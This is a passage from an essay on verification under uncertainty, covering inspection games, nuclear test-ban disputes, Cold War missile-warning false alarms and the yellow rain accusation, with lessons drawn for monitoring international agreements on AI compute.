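With the 5% threshold and the first test alone, the inspector needs 0.6 true alarms a year to justify acting on 12 false ones. At a 90% detection rate, this requires a violation in two years out of three. If the inspector waits for two independent alarms, there are 0.12 false ones a year, and one violation in about 135 years is enough to justify acting. The second test therefore reduces cheating by making it reasonable to act on an alarm, even though it slightly lowers the chance of detecting a given violation.

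The inspector can do better still by announcing a policy in advance and sticking to it, which Avenhaus et al. call leadership. If it promises to punish every double alarm, a cheat faces an 81% chance of punishment, far above one third, so a calculating state will not cheat. But then every double alarm is false. About once every eight years, the inspector must either punish a state it has good reason to think innocent or break its promise and weaken the deterrent.

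Punishing only some double alarms at random would also work, as long as the share was above 41%, since $0.41 \times 0.81$ is about one third. It is hard to imagine a government choosing whom to sanction by lottery. Random inspections are much easier to accept, and an inspector could promise them without claiming to believe each alarm. All these calculations assume that the state knows the odds and weighs its gains rationally. They also leave out how each punishment changes the next year's game, which matters a lot once the two sides can retaliate.

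### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and had to agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

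An inspection game shows why scientists could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose 100 tremors a year are ambiguous, ten of them are secret tests, inspectors choose at random and every visit to a test site finds proof. Three inspections then have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven have a 53% chance. If the penalty for being caught is twice the gain from testing, seven inspections are enough to deter the programme but three are not. If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of being caught is enough, so three inspections suffice. If the penalty is only half the gain, even seven are too few. Seismologists can estimate how many tremors are ambiguous, but they have no special knowledge of how Khrushchev would have weighed the penalty against the gain.

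Another weakness of a fixed quota is that the inspector can run out of visits. Von Stengel studied games with this kind of limit and describes how the inspector can induce lawful behaviour by committing to a strategy, but only while inspections remain. If the United States had used its third visit by August, it would have had no more until January. It would therefore have had some reason to save its visits, and the Soviet Union might have noticed.

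Daley thinks each government's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Inspections also gave the inspectors a chance to spy, so Moscow had reason to want few of them even if it intended to comply.

### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997 a small tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, and American officials asked Russia whether it had secretly broken its pledge not to test. Russia denied it and demanded an apology. According to Nilsen (1997), the *Washington Times* repeated the suspicion on 28 August.

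The best evidence against a test was the tremor's location, because a seismic signal that matches an explosion is much weaker evidence of a test if it comes from under the sea, far from the test site's tunnels. Ringdal (1997), writing for the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR, says that its analysts very quickly confirmed "beyond doubt" that the event was under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. NORSAR's location estimate had an uncertainty of about 10 km, although Ringdal warns that this figure is itself uncertain. Nilsen describes an American Air Force study that put the event about 130 km from the site and concluded that it was most likely a small earthquake.

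The US government still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). Part of the reason was that analysts had also seen activity at the test site that resembled preparations for earlier tests, so they were already expecting a test when the ground shook. Russia said it was conducting subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction and which the treaty allows. The United States was doing the same in Nevada. The activity should have raised the probability of a test only modestly, because preparations for a permitted experiment can look much like preparations for a forbidden explosion.

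In November the CIA published the conclusions of an outside panel, which found that the tremor was almost certainly unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear. But the panel said that experts could not tell from the seismic data whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticises the panel for leaving this open. It points to a very small aftershock at the same place several hours later, which is characteristic of an earthquake, and argues that the panel's evasion made the international monitoring system look less capable than it was. The newspaper report *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* cites officials and scientists who blamed the delay in clearing Russia partly on distrust and partly on reluctance to admit a mistake.

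Pellegrino (2019) notes that American officials later accepted that the tremor was an earthquake but maintained that the activity at the site had looked like preparation for a test. This position was defensible, since the activity had occurred. But the activity was weaker evidence in November than it had seemed in August, when the tremor appeared to confirm it.

### A weak signal from Lop Nur

A much harder case arose in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban. DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity so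 that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the test ban, replied on the day of the speech that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which a Chinese ambassador cited this statement in China's defence. But the CTBTO had also said that its network could detect tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. If the network would not have identified a much smaller test, the absence of an alarm is almost equally likely whether or not such a test took place. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence either way about a small test.

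On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from the Chinese test grounds at Lop Nur, had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75. He thought there was very little chance that it was anything else, and ruled out mining blasts and an earthquake (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*). The same day the CTBTO confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the CTBTO said that it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

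NORSAR also examined the signal. The compressional waves, which push and pull the ground in the direction they travel, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions typically produce this pattern. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that the signal was weak and was recorded at a single station, so it might still have been a natural event (Connecticut Public, 2026).

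Yeaw and Dando could look at the same waves and differ so much if they started with different estimates of how likely an explosion was. To use invented numbers, suppose 90% of explosions and 10% of small earthquakes produce such a pattern at a single station. The pattern then multiplies the odds of an explosion by nine. Somebody who started with a 1% probability should end at about 8%, and somebody who started at 30%, perhaps because of secret intelligence, should end at about 79%. An explosion also need not be nuclear. In September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

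*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), makes the strongest published case for taking the accusation seriously. It accepts that the evidence is inconclusive but argues that China has good reason to test, since it has conducted only 45 acknowledged tests against more than 1,000 by the United States. It also argues that the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. The State Department estimates the yield at 10 tons. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so SWP calculates a true yield of 200 to 400 tons, too large for a permitted experiment.

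That last step is circular, because the factor of 20 to 40 applies only if China muffled the blast in a cavity. Without a cavity, the yield is still 10 tons, which conventional explosives could produce. The cavity-collapse theory also has a problem, since the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart, much too far for a single cavern. Locations for such weak signals can be badly wrong, and NORSAR warned that it could not locate the event precisely, so the distance doesn't refute the theory. But the same uncertainty makes it harder to place the event under the test site.

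More sensitive analysis might help. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data from 21 to 23 June for signals resembling those of earlier tremors nearby. The official bulletin listed one event in the region over the three days, and it was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's method produced 30. Most occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which he takes as a hint that they were largely mining and other industrial activity. Analysts have yet to review these automatic results, so some may not be real. But a more sensitive monitor needs a lower false-alarm rate to avoid becoming less trustworthy, because it has more events to judge. If the three days were typical, the region would have more than 3,600 such events a year, and a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 36 false alarms.

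An inspection could have settled the matter more directly. The treaty provides for on-site inspections and consultations about suspicious events only once it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament centre in Vienna, adds that the time elapsed since 2020 makes verification even harder.

### Who decides what is adequate

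Washington and Beijing could both want the alleged test investigated fairly and still disagree about how much evidence is enough. Nancy Gallagher argues in her history of nuclear verification that setting this standard is always partly a political choice. As Daley summarises her argument, scientists can measure instruments' detection limits and false-alarm rates, and these restrict what anyone can reasonably claim. They do not determine how much of the remaining risk a government should tolerate. In the threshold formula, engineers can supply the likelihood ratio, but politicians have to supply the losses and usually much of the base rate.

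Decoupling was an early example. The technique was real, but nobody could be sure how well it would work in a particular kind of rock, or whether the digging and leaking gas would reveal it. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and treated any chance of success as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard the technique was and how much a cheat would lose if it failed. Both sides could cite correct facts about cavities and seismic waves, because those facts did not determine how much risk was acceptable.

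The science still matters. The location of the 1997 tremor made the original accusation untenable, whatever officials thought of Russia. When an event is small enough, as in the 2020 case, the measurements leave a wide range of reasonable opinion, and a government's other interests can have more influence on which view it adopts.

Daley expects the same argument over compute. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon, and how to count a run split between several companies. Some objections would expose real defects, but others would come from people who opposed the agreement anyway and could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it. Stricter standards would also require more intrusive monitoring, which would make the other side more worried about spying and less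 willing to give access.

Daley suggests testing the monitors against kinds of cheating that both sides agreed on beforehand, with independent teams repeating the tests and publishing the uncertainty in their results. This would at least give the two governments a common false-alarm rate to use in Bayes' rule. They would still have to trust the people who ran the tests, and he admits that without this trust there would be no shared assurance.

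## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Governments have acted on many alarms from missile-warning systems, though none has yet had to act on one from a compute monitor. Some records of the missile alarms are now public, and they describe what the officers on duty saw, what they prepared to do and how they discovered that the alarm was false.

The American system around 1980 used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's motor and radars to track the missile in flight. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, processed the data and passed the results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The others were at the Pentagon and at a backup site in Maryland. All three also received some data directly from the satellites and radars.

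### Seven conferences a day

After a series of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the missile warning system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of emergency telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference when a sensor picked up something that needed explaining, or when they had moved or adjusted a sensor. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and started measures to help the forces survive an attack. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

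| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine missile display conferences** | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| **Missile display conferences about a possible threat** | 78 | 69 |
| **Threat assessment conferences** | 2 | 2 |
| **Missile attack conferences** | 0 | 0 |

That makes 3,850 display conferences in 18 months, or about seven a day. Roughly one in 26 concerned a possible threat. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Natural events can look like a launch to an infrared satellite. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a real launch. The Pentagon therefore accepted many false indications and relied on people to dismiss them.

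Two of the four threat assessment conferences had fairly simple causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a piece of rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon phoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning. He called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On the night of 14 March 1980 Soviet forces launched four missiles near the Kuril Islands for training, and one missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that this conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

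### The test data of November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. A simulated attack from a test had entered the live warning display, according to an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter and that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's officers could not immediately tell that it was a simulation, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

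Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The screen showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars that should have been tracking the missiles showed none. Brown told Carter that the conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the test data's appearance and NORAD's formal assessment. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard.

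Accounts differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Brown and Forden could both be right, because a crew can receive a warning without its alert level changing. Brown wrote within days and had the military's records, although he also wanted to reassure the president.

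According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software on the warning computers, and the test data somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat this mistaken explanation. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Before the incident, they had asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request was refused for lack of money.

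NORAD opened a separate test centre in September 1980. Before then, its warning system twice more treated test data as real, on 5 and 6 March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). No forces moved on either day. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. NORAD had told all users about that test 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open to them, so everyone concerned knew about the mistake at once.

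The Soviet Union and the United States quarrelled for more than a month about the alarm of 9 November, which had lasted minutes. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply gratuitously insulting and told his superiors that the complacency about false alerts disturbed him. The Soviets complained again on 19 December.

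### The failed chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own screens were clear. Even so, in under two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start their engines. The display then cleared, and the crews switched off the engines but stayed on board.

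Six minutes after the first warning, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 intercontinental missiles, and then 220, as having already landed. Officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and the screens did not match.

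The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But standing procedures also required the Pacific Command to ready its airborne command post whenever such a conference was called. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

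The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent out messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see the false numbers they were sending to everyone else. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned, leading SAC's bomber crews to start their engines again.

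One well-known story probably belongs to this incident. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report first 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the June alarm came in the middle of the night and the November one came in the morning. But the story is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Brown's statement that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

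SAC prepared its bombers so quickly because an attack could destroy them on the ground. Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) explained that it therefore had to raise their alert status on any warning, however unlikely. Hart and Goldwater thought this was prudent and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. Congress's auditors at the GAO were more worried. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says the false messages nearly caused an international crisis, and a GAO witness testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible, because a mistaken bomber takeoff would have been a premature reaction and might have alarmed Moscow, but a nuclear attack would still have required several more decisions.

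SAC changed its procedure so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data sent directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Brown also worried that after repeated false alarms somebody would ignore a real one.

### Sunlight on clouds

Soviet early-warning satellites watched American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected a lot of sunlight towards the satellite. The system, which had been operating for about a year, reported five missile launches. US-Soviet relations were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

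Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge of the bunker that received the warning. He later told journalists that he had refused to pass it on as real because "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles" (quoted in Forden). No missiles arrived. The Soviet Union then launched satellites into a different orbit, apparently so that one of them could always see the missile fields without the glare.

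A Soviet attack would have required more than Petrov's endorsement of the warning, although some popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. His superiors would also have had to believe a report from a new satellite system, keep believing it while their ground radars detected nothing, and launch a full-scale attack in reply to five missiles. Forden suggests that the Soviet command may have been unwilling to start a war on such evidence. But he also thinks that if the glare had produced hundreds of false launch detections, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake.

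Petrov's reasoning would not have worked in that case, or in November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed an attack of a realistic size. His report was unlikely to cause a launch by itself, largely because the false attack he saw happened to be small.

### An exercise that looked like preparation

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise could look alarming even if every Soviet sensor worked correctly, because NATO really was rehearsing a nuclear war. Soviet forces flew extra intelligence missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Germany, saw signs of this and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response, and the exercise ended on schedule.

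In 1984, American intelligence judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the intelligence agencies' work, was much less confident of this. It concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

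The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents that support the board. In a 1981 speech, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. On the Archive's reading, senior Soviet officials feared in 1983, "to varying degrees", that an attack might come under cover of an exercise. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that there was no real war scare.

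The documents are good evidence that Soviet officials worried about a surprise attack in general, but weaker evidence that the leadership expected one that week. An agency whose main objective is not to miss an attack will collect and pass on many false signs of one, and its chiefs may repeat the warnings without quite believing them. Heightened readiness is also ambiguous, because a cautious commander might order it against a danger he thought unlikely.

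### The research rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles. It looked to Russian radar crews like a submarine-launched American missile that would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. The scientists had given notice of the launch, but the notice evidently did not reach the radar crews.

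President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects a Russian president with his military advisers in an emergency. But the rocket flew away from Russia, and the alarm ended within minutes.

Forden's own evidence suggests a less dramatic event than his description of Russia as poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack. Russia still had satellites watching the American missile fields around the clock, and he is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no attack from there. Yeltsin consulted his advisers about a single unexplained rocket, as the procedure presumably required. The risk was still real, because a blinding strike is supposed to come before the main attack, so a lack of other launches would have been only partly reassuring in the first minutes.

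### Two theories of accidents

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, studied incidents like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare two theories about dangerous technology. According to high-reliability theory, an organisation can run a hazardous system safely if its leaders put safety first and it has backup parts and staff, trains its people well and learns from mistakes. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal-accident theory, serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, whatever the staff do, because the parts interact in ways that nobody foresees and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anybody to step in.

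The incidents of 1979 and 1980 offer some support for high-reliability theory. Separate sensors exposed every error, officers used good judgement and NORAD made repairs. But the chip incident also illustrates almost perfectly Perrow's argument that safety measures can themselves cause failures. The constant test messages were meant to show that the lines were working, and without them the faulty chip could not have filled SAC's screen with false reports of missiles. The conference that the duty officer called to calm everyone down led to another aircraft taking off.

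Sagan favoured normal-accident theory. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms were symptoms of deeper flaws in the command system, but that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. In a memo published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, a White House official opposed a study of the warning system because it would attract people who would turn the system into an "analysts' amusement park". According to a 1985 GAO summary, false events were still occurring.

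Sagan also argued that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had happened to test missiles during a computer fault. The senators' figures give a rough estimate of that risk. In the first half of 1980, sensors detected something potentially threatening about once every two and a half days. If these detections came at random, the chance of one occurring during the 32-minute alarm on 3 June was a little under 1%. The chance would be higher in a crisis, since both sides would be moving forces and watching more closely.

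### What a record of survival can prove

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear war, but this is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. Suppose the chance that a serious false alarm causes a war is either 0.1% or 10%. The probability of getting through five alarms without a war is $0.999^5 \approx 99.5\%$ in the first case and $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ in the second, so that outcome is likely either way. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should, after five alarms without a war, give the lower one a probability of only 63%.

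It would take about 3,000 serious alarms without a war to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one leading to war is below 0.1%. At a rate of four threat assessment conferences every 18 months, that would take more than a thousand years.

The record is also biased toward false alarms that ended well, because if one had started a nuclear war, there might be few historians left to write about it. It is incomplete, too. NORAD kept no records of false warnings from its computers before June 1980, although its staff thought there might be two or three a year, and much of what is public about the Soviet alarm in 1983 comes from interviews with Petrov.

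A fault tree makes better use of the evidence. It starts from the accident, works back to the failures that would have to combine to cause it, and estimates each of them separately. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used this method in 2013 to estimate the risk that a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. Their model combines the rate of false alarms with the chance that a crisis is under way and the chance that leaders would respond by launching. A much simpler version looks like this:

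$$\text{launches a year} = \text{serious alarms a year} \times \text{share still unresolved at the deadline} \times \text{chance that leaders launch}$$

The first number is about 2.7, based on the senators' figures. Nobody has observed the other two. If the unresolved share is between 0.1% and 10%, and the chance of launching is between 1% and 20%, the result ranges from about one launch in 37,000 years to one in 19 years. These ranges are invented, but any honest estimate will have a wide range because the least certain numbers concern decisions that no leader has ever faced.

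The assumption about crises is especially important. If leaders would launch only during a crisis, and crises take up 2% of the time, the estimate falls by a factor of fifty, unless false alarms are more common in a crisis or harder to resolve. Policy also matters, because an unresolved alarm is much less dangerous if leaders don't have the option to launch missiles on electronic warning. In 1979 Odom argued against adding that option because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (quoted by the National Security Archive).

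### What carries over to compute

The strongest lesson for compute monitoring is probably that analysts should be able to see the original readings. In June 1980 the sensors worked properly, but the equipment that passed on their results introduced an error. Officers recognised the error because they could compare NORAD's messages with data that had not gone through NORAD. Governments could not make a similar comparison if a monitor sent them only a final verdict on each data centre.

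Routine alarms are useful for a similar reason. American officers held seven conferences a day and so learned what harmless events looked like. The first people to monitor a compute agreement would lack this experience, so their first unexplained reading might seem far more remarkable than it was. They could gain some experience by running the system for a year or two before anyone made accusations based on its results.

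Calm relations should help too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tension in November 1979 made people sceptical from the start. Relations were not especially good, as the exchange with Brezhnev showed, but no particular dispute gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack that morning. A state behind in AI would always have a plausible reason to train in secret, so a compute monitor might rarely have this advantage.

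The comparison fails more seriously when a second sensor detects nothing. Suppose an officer puts the chance of a mass attack at 50%, and the satellites and radars would miss such an attack one time in a thousand. If they detect nothing, the probability falls to 0.1%. Suppose an analyst also puts the chance that a country is hiding a cluster of a thousand chips at 50%, but a satellite search would find it only one time in five. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 44%. Even five independent searches that found nothing would leave it at 25%. Separate sensors can therefore quickly rule out a missile attack, but they may do little to rule out secret training, which could take place in an ordinary building.

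In March 1980 the Soviet missiles landed in Kamchatka, which settled the question. A suspicion of secret training can't be resolved that quickly, as the opening section explained, but it usually leaves more time to check. SAC compared the data before taking most of its precautions, even with missiles supposedly half an hour away, so a government with weeks to spare could do the same.

Of the five episodes, Able Archer most resembles a dispute about compute. The Soviet observations were largely accurate, but it was hard to tell what NATO intended. The immediate danger passed when the exercise ended without an attack, but the two sides' records did not settle what each had believed. Similarly, every finding about the company that moved 2,000 chips and filed its paperwork late was accurate, but analysts would still have to decide what it intended to do with the chips.

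## How a weak finding becomes an official accusation

A suspected treaty violation can stay unresolved for months, so ministers have time to make a public accusation that they cannot easily withdraw. The false missile alarms, by contrast, ended before any government had told the public that it was under attack. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a poison that witnesses called "yellow rain". The evidence was thin, and later tests contradicted most of it. In the same period, American officials correctly blamed a Soviet military laboratory for an anthrax outbreak, though that evidence was also incomplete.

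### Refugees and yellow spots

The Hmong, an ethnic group from the highlands of Laos, had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War with CIA support. After the communist victory in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese forces attacked their villages, and tens of thousands fled to Thailand. In September 1978 the American embassy in Bangkok reported that some refugees described poison gas coming from aircraft. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) quotes the embassy's advice to treat these accounts as "raw information rather than confirmed fact". Soldiers of the Khmer Rouge, who had ruled Cambodia until Vietnam invaded, made similar claims.

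The US government sent interviewers in 1979. Refugees most often described the poison as yellow and falling like rain, and some handed in leaves or bark with yellow spots a few millimetres across. By the end of 1981, the alleged total for Laos alone was 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*).

The interviewers had little chance of meeting anyone who disagreed. The Army team's interpreters picked only refugees who said they had witnessed an attack, and the questionnaire began by asking about their health before "this incident". Suppose a camp holds 40,000 people, and 1% of them wrongly believe they have seen a gas attack. An interviewer who asks to meet only witnesses can talk to 400 people, all of whom will confirm the story.

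Army chemists tested the samples for known chemical weapons and found none. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an Army toxicologist, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds produce on grain. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then tested a leaf and stem from Cambodia and reported finding three trichothecenes.

### Twenty-seven days

*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reconstructs what happened next from declassified memos. Watson told the intelligence agencies about the result in a secret message on 17 August. Two weeks later the office of Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, asked for a version for public release. Watson and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised", because no second test had confirmed the first, but they agreed after hearing that the news would come out anyway. The Los Angeles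 Times (1987) reported that Burt overruled her. On 3 September Burt advised Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, to keep the result from the press for the time being to secure "the maximum impact". Haig announced it in West Berlin on 13 September.

Haig had one positive test of one sample, and there were reasons to doubt the sample. It reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water, but the soldiers had seen no spraying aircraft or chemical shells. An American doctor who examined the patients attributed their illness to malaria, other natural diseases and perhaps battle fatigue. According to a note with the sample, mould was growing on it, which was an obvious possible source of a mould toxin.

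The public claims soon became stronger. The Christian Science Monitor's *US identifies Soviet 'yellow rain' toxin* cited official sources as saying that Washington had conclusive evidence. In February 1982 intelligence analysts wrote that their evidence of the Soviet role "does not constitute proof in the scientific sense", although they found the case "thoroughly convincing". That month Haig told a television interviewer that more "incontrovertible evidence" was arriving every day, a statement Phillips (1982) cited with approval in *Moscow's Poison War*. The Congressional Research Service (1983) still described the public evidence as mostly eyewitness and second-hand accounts.

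### What other laboratories found

The Minnesota laboratory later reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in about 20 people. A laboratory at Rutgers University found them in a yellow powder that ABC News had obtained. The highest level the Minnesota laboratory reported in any alleged attack sample was 143 parts per million, and some blood samples contained only a few parts per billion. Contamination in a laboratory can easily produce such levels, and the Minnesota laboratory had worked with larger quantities of the same toxins for years. Government laboratories in four countries then developed stricter tests.

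| Laboratory | Samples tested | Trichothecenes reported |
|---|---|---|
| **University of Minnesota** | Environmental samples; blood, urine and tissue | In 5 environmental samples and about 20 people |
| **Rutgers University** | Yellow powder from Laos; tissue from one autopsy | In both |
| **US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory** | 251 environmental samples | None |
| **Porton Down, Britain** | About 50 environmental and 20 biomedical samples | None |
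| **Swedish defence research institute** | About 50 samples | None |
| **French defence research centre** | Number not given | None |

If even 5% of the Army's 251 samples had contained detectable toxin, the chance of finding none would have been $0.95^{251}$, or about one in 400,000. The Army and Porton Down also tested portions of the powder in which Minnesota had found 143 parts per million. Neither found any toxin, though both should have been able to detect a few parts per million.

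A positive blood test is useful evidence only if people who were never exposed usually test negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by military medical intelligence in which 24 of 146 such people, known as controls, tested positive. But in their 2007 re-examination of the case, *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer write that every control tested negative and 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive. If both counts of positives are right, 18% of alleged victims and 16% of controls tested positive. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so a positive test is almost worthless as evidence of exposure. However, two groups of 146 people would be an odd coincidence, so somebody may have confused victims with controls. Nobody can repeat the tests because the samples no longer exist.

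The British government had publicly supported the accusation in 1982, and it did not release Porton Down's negative results until May 1986. Robinson and colleagues report that in the meantime, American officials and journalists claimed that the results confirmed the charge and that Britain was withholding them to avoid upsetting Moscow.

### Pollen

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down looked at a yellow sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American government laboratories had been testing such samples since 1979 without identifying their main ingredient. Scientists in several countries eventually examined at least 100 of the samples, and all were mostly pollen.

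American officials made the pollen part of the accusation. Watson told reporters that the poison passed through the skin while wet, and that once it dried, pollen-sized dust carried it into the lungs. But the dried spots showed no tendency to turn into dust. When someone asked another official why every sample contained pollen, he replied that the Americans had not been in the Soviet factory. He could have said the same about any ingredient, so no discovery about the samples could have counted against the theory.

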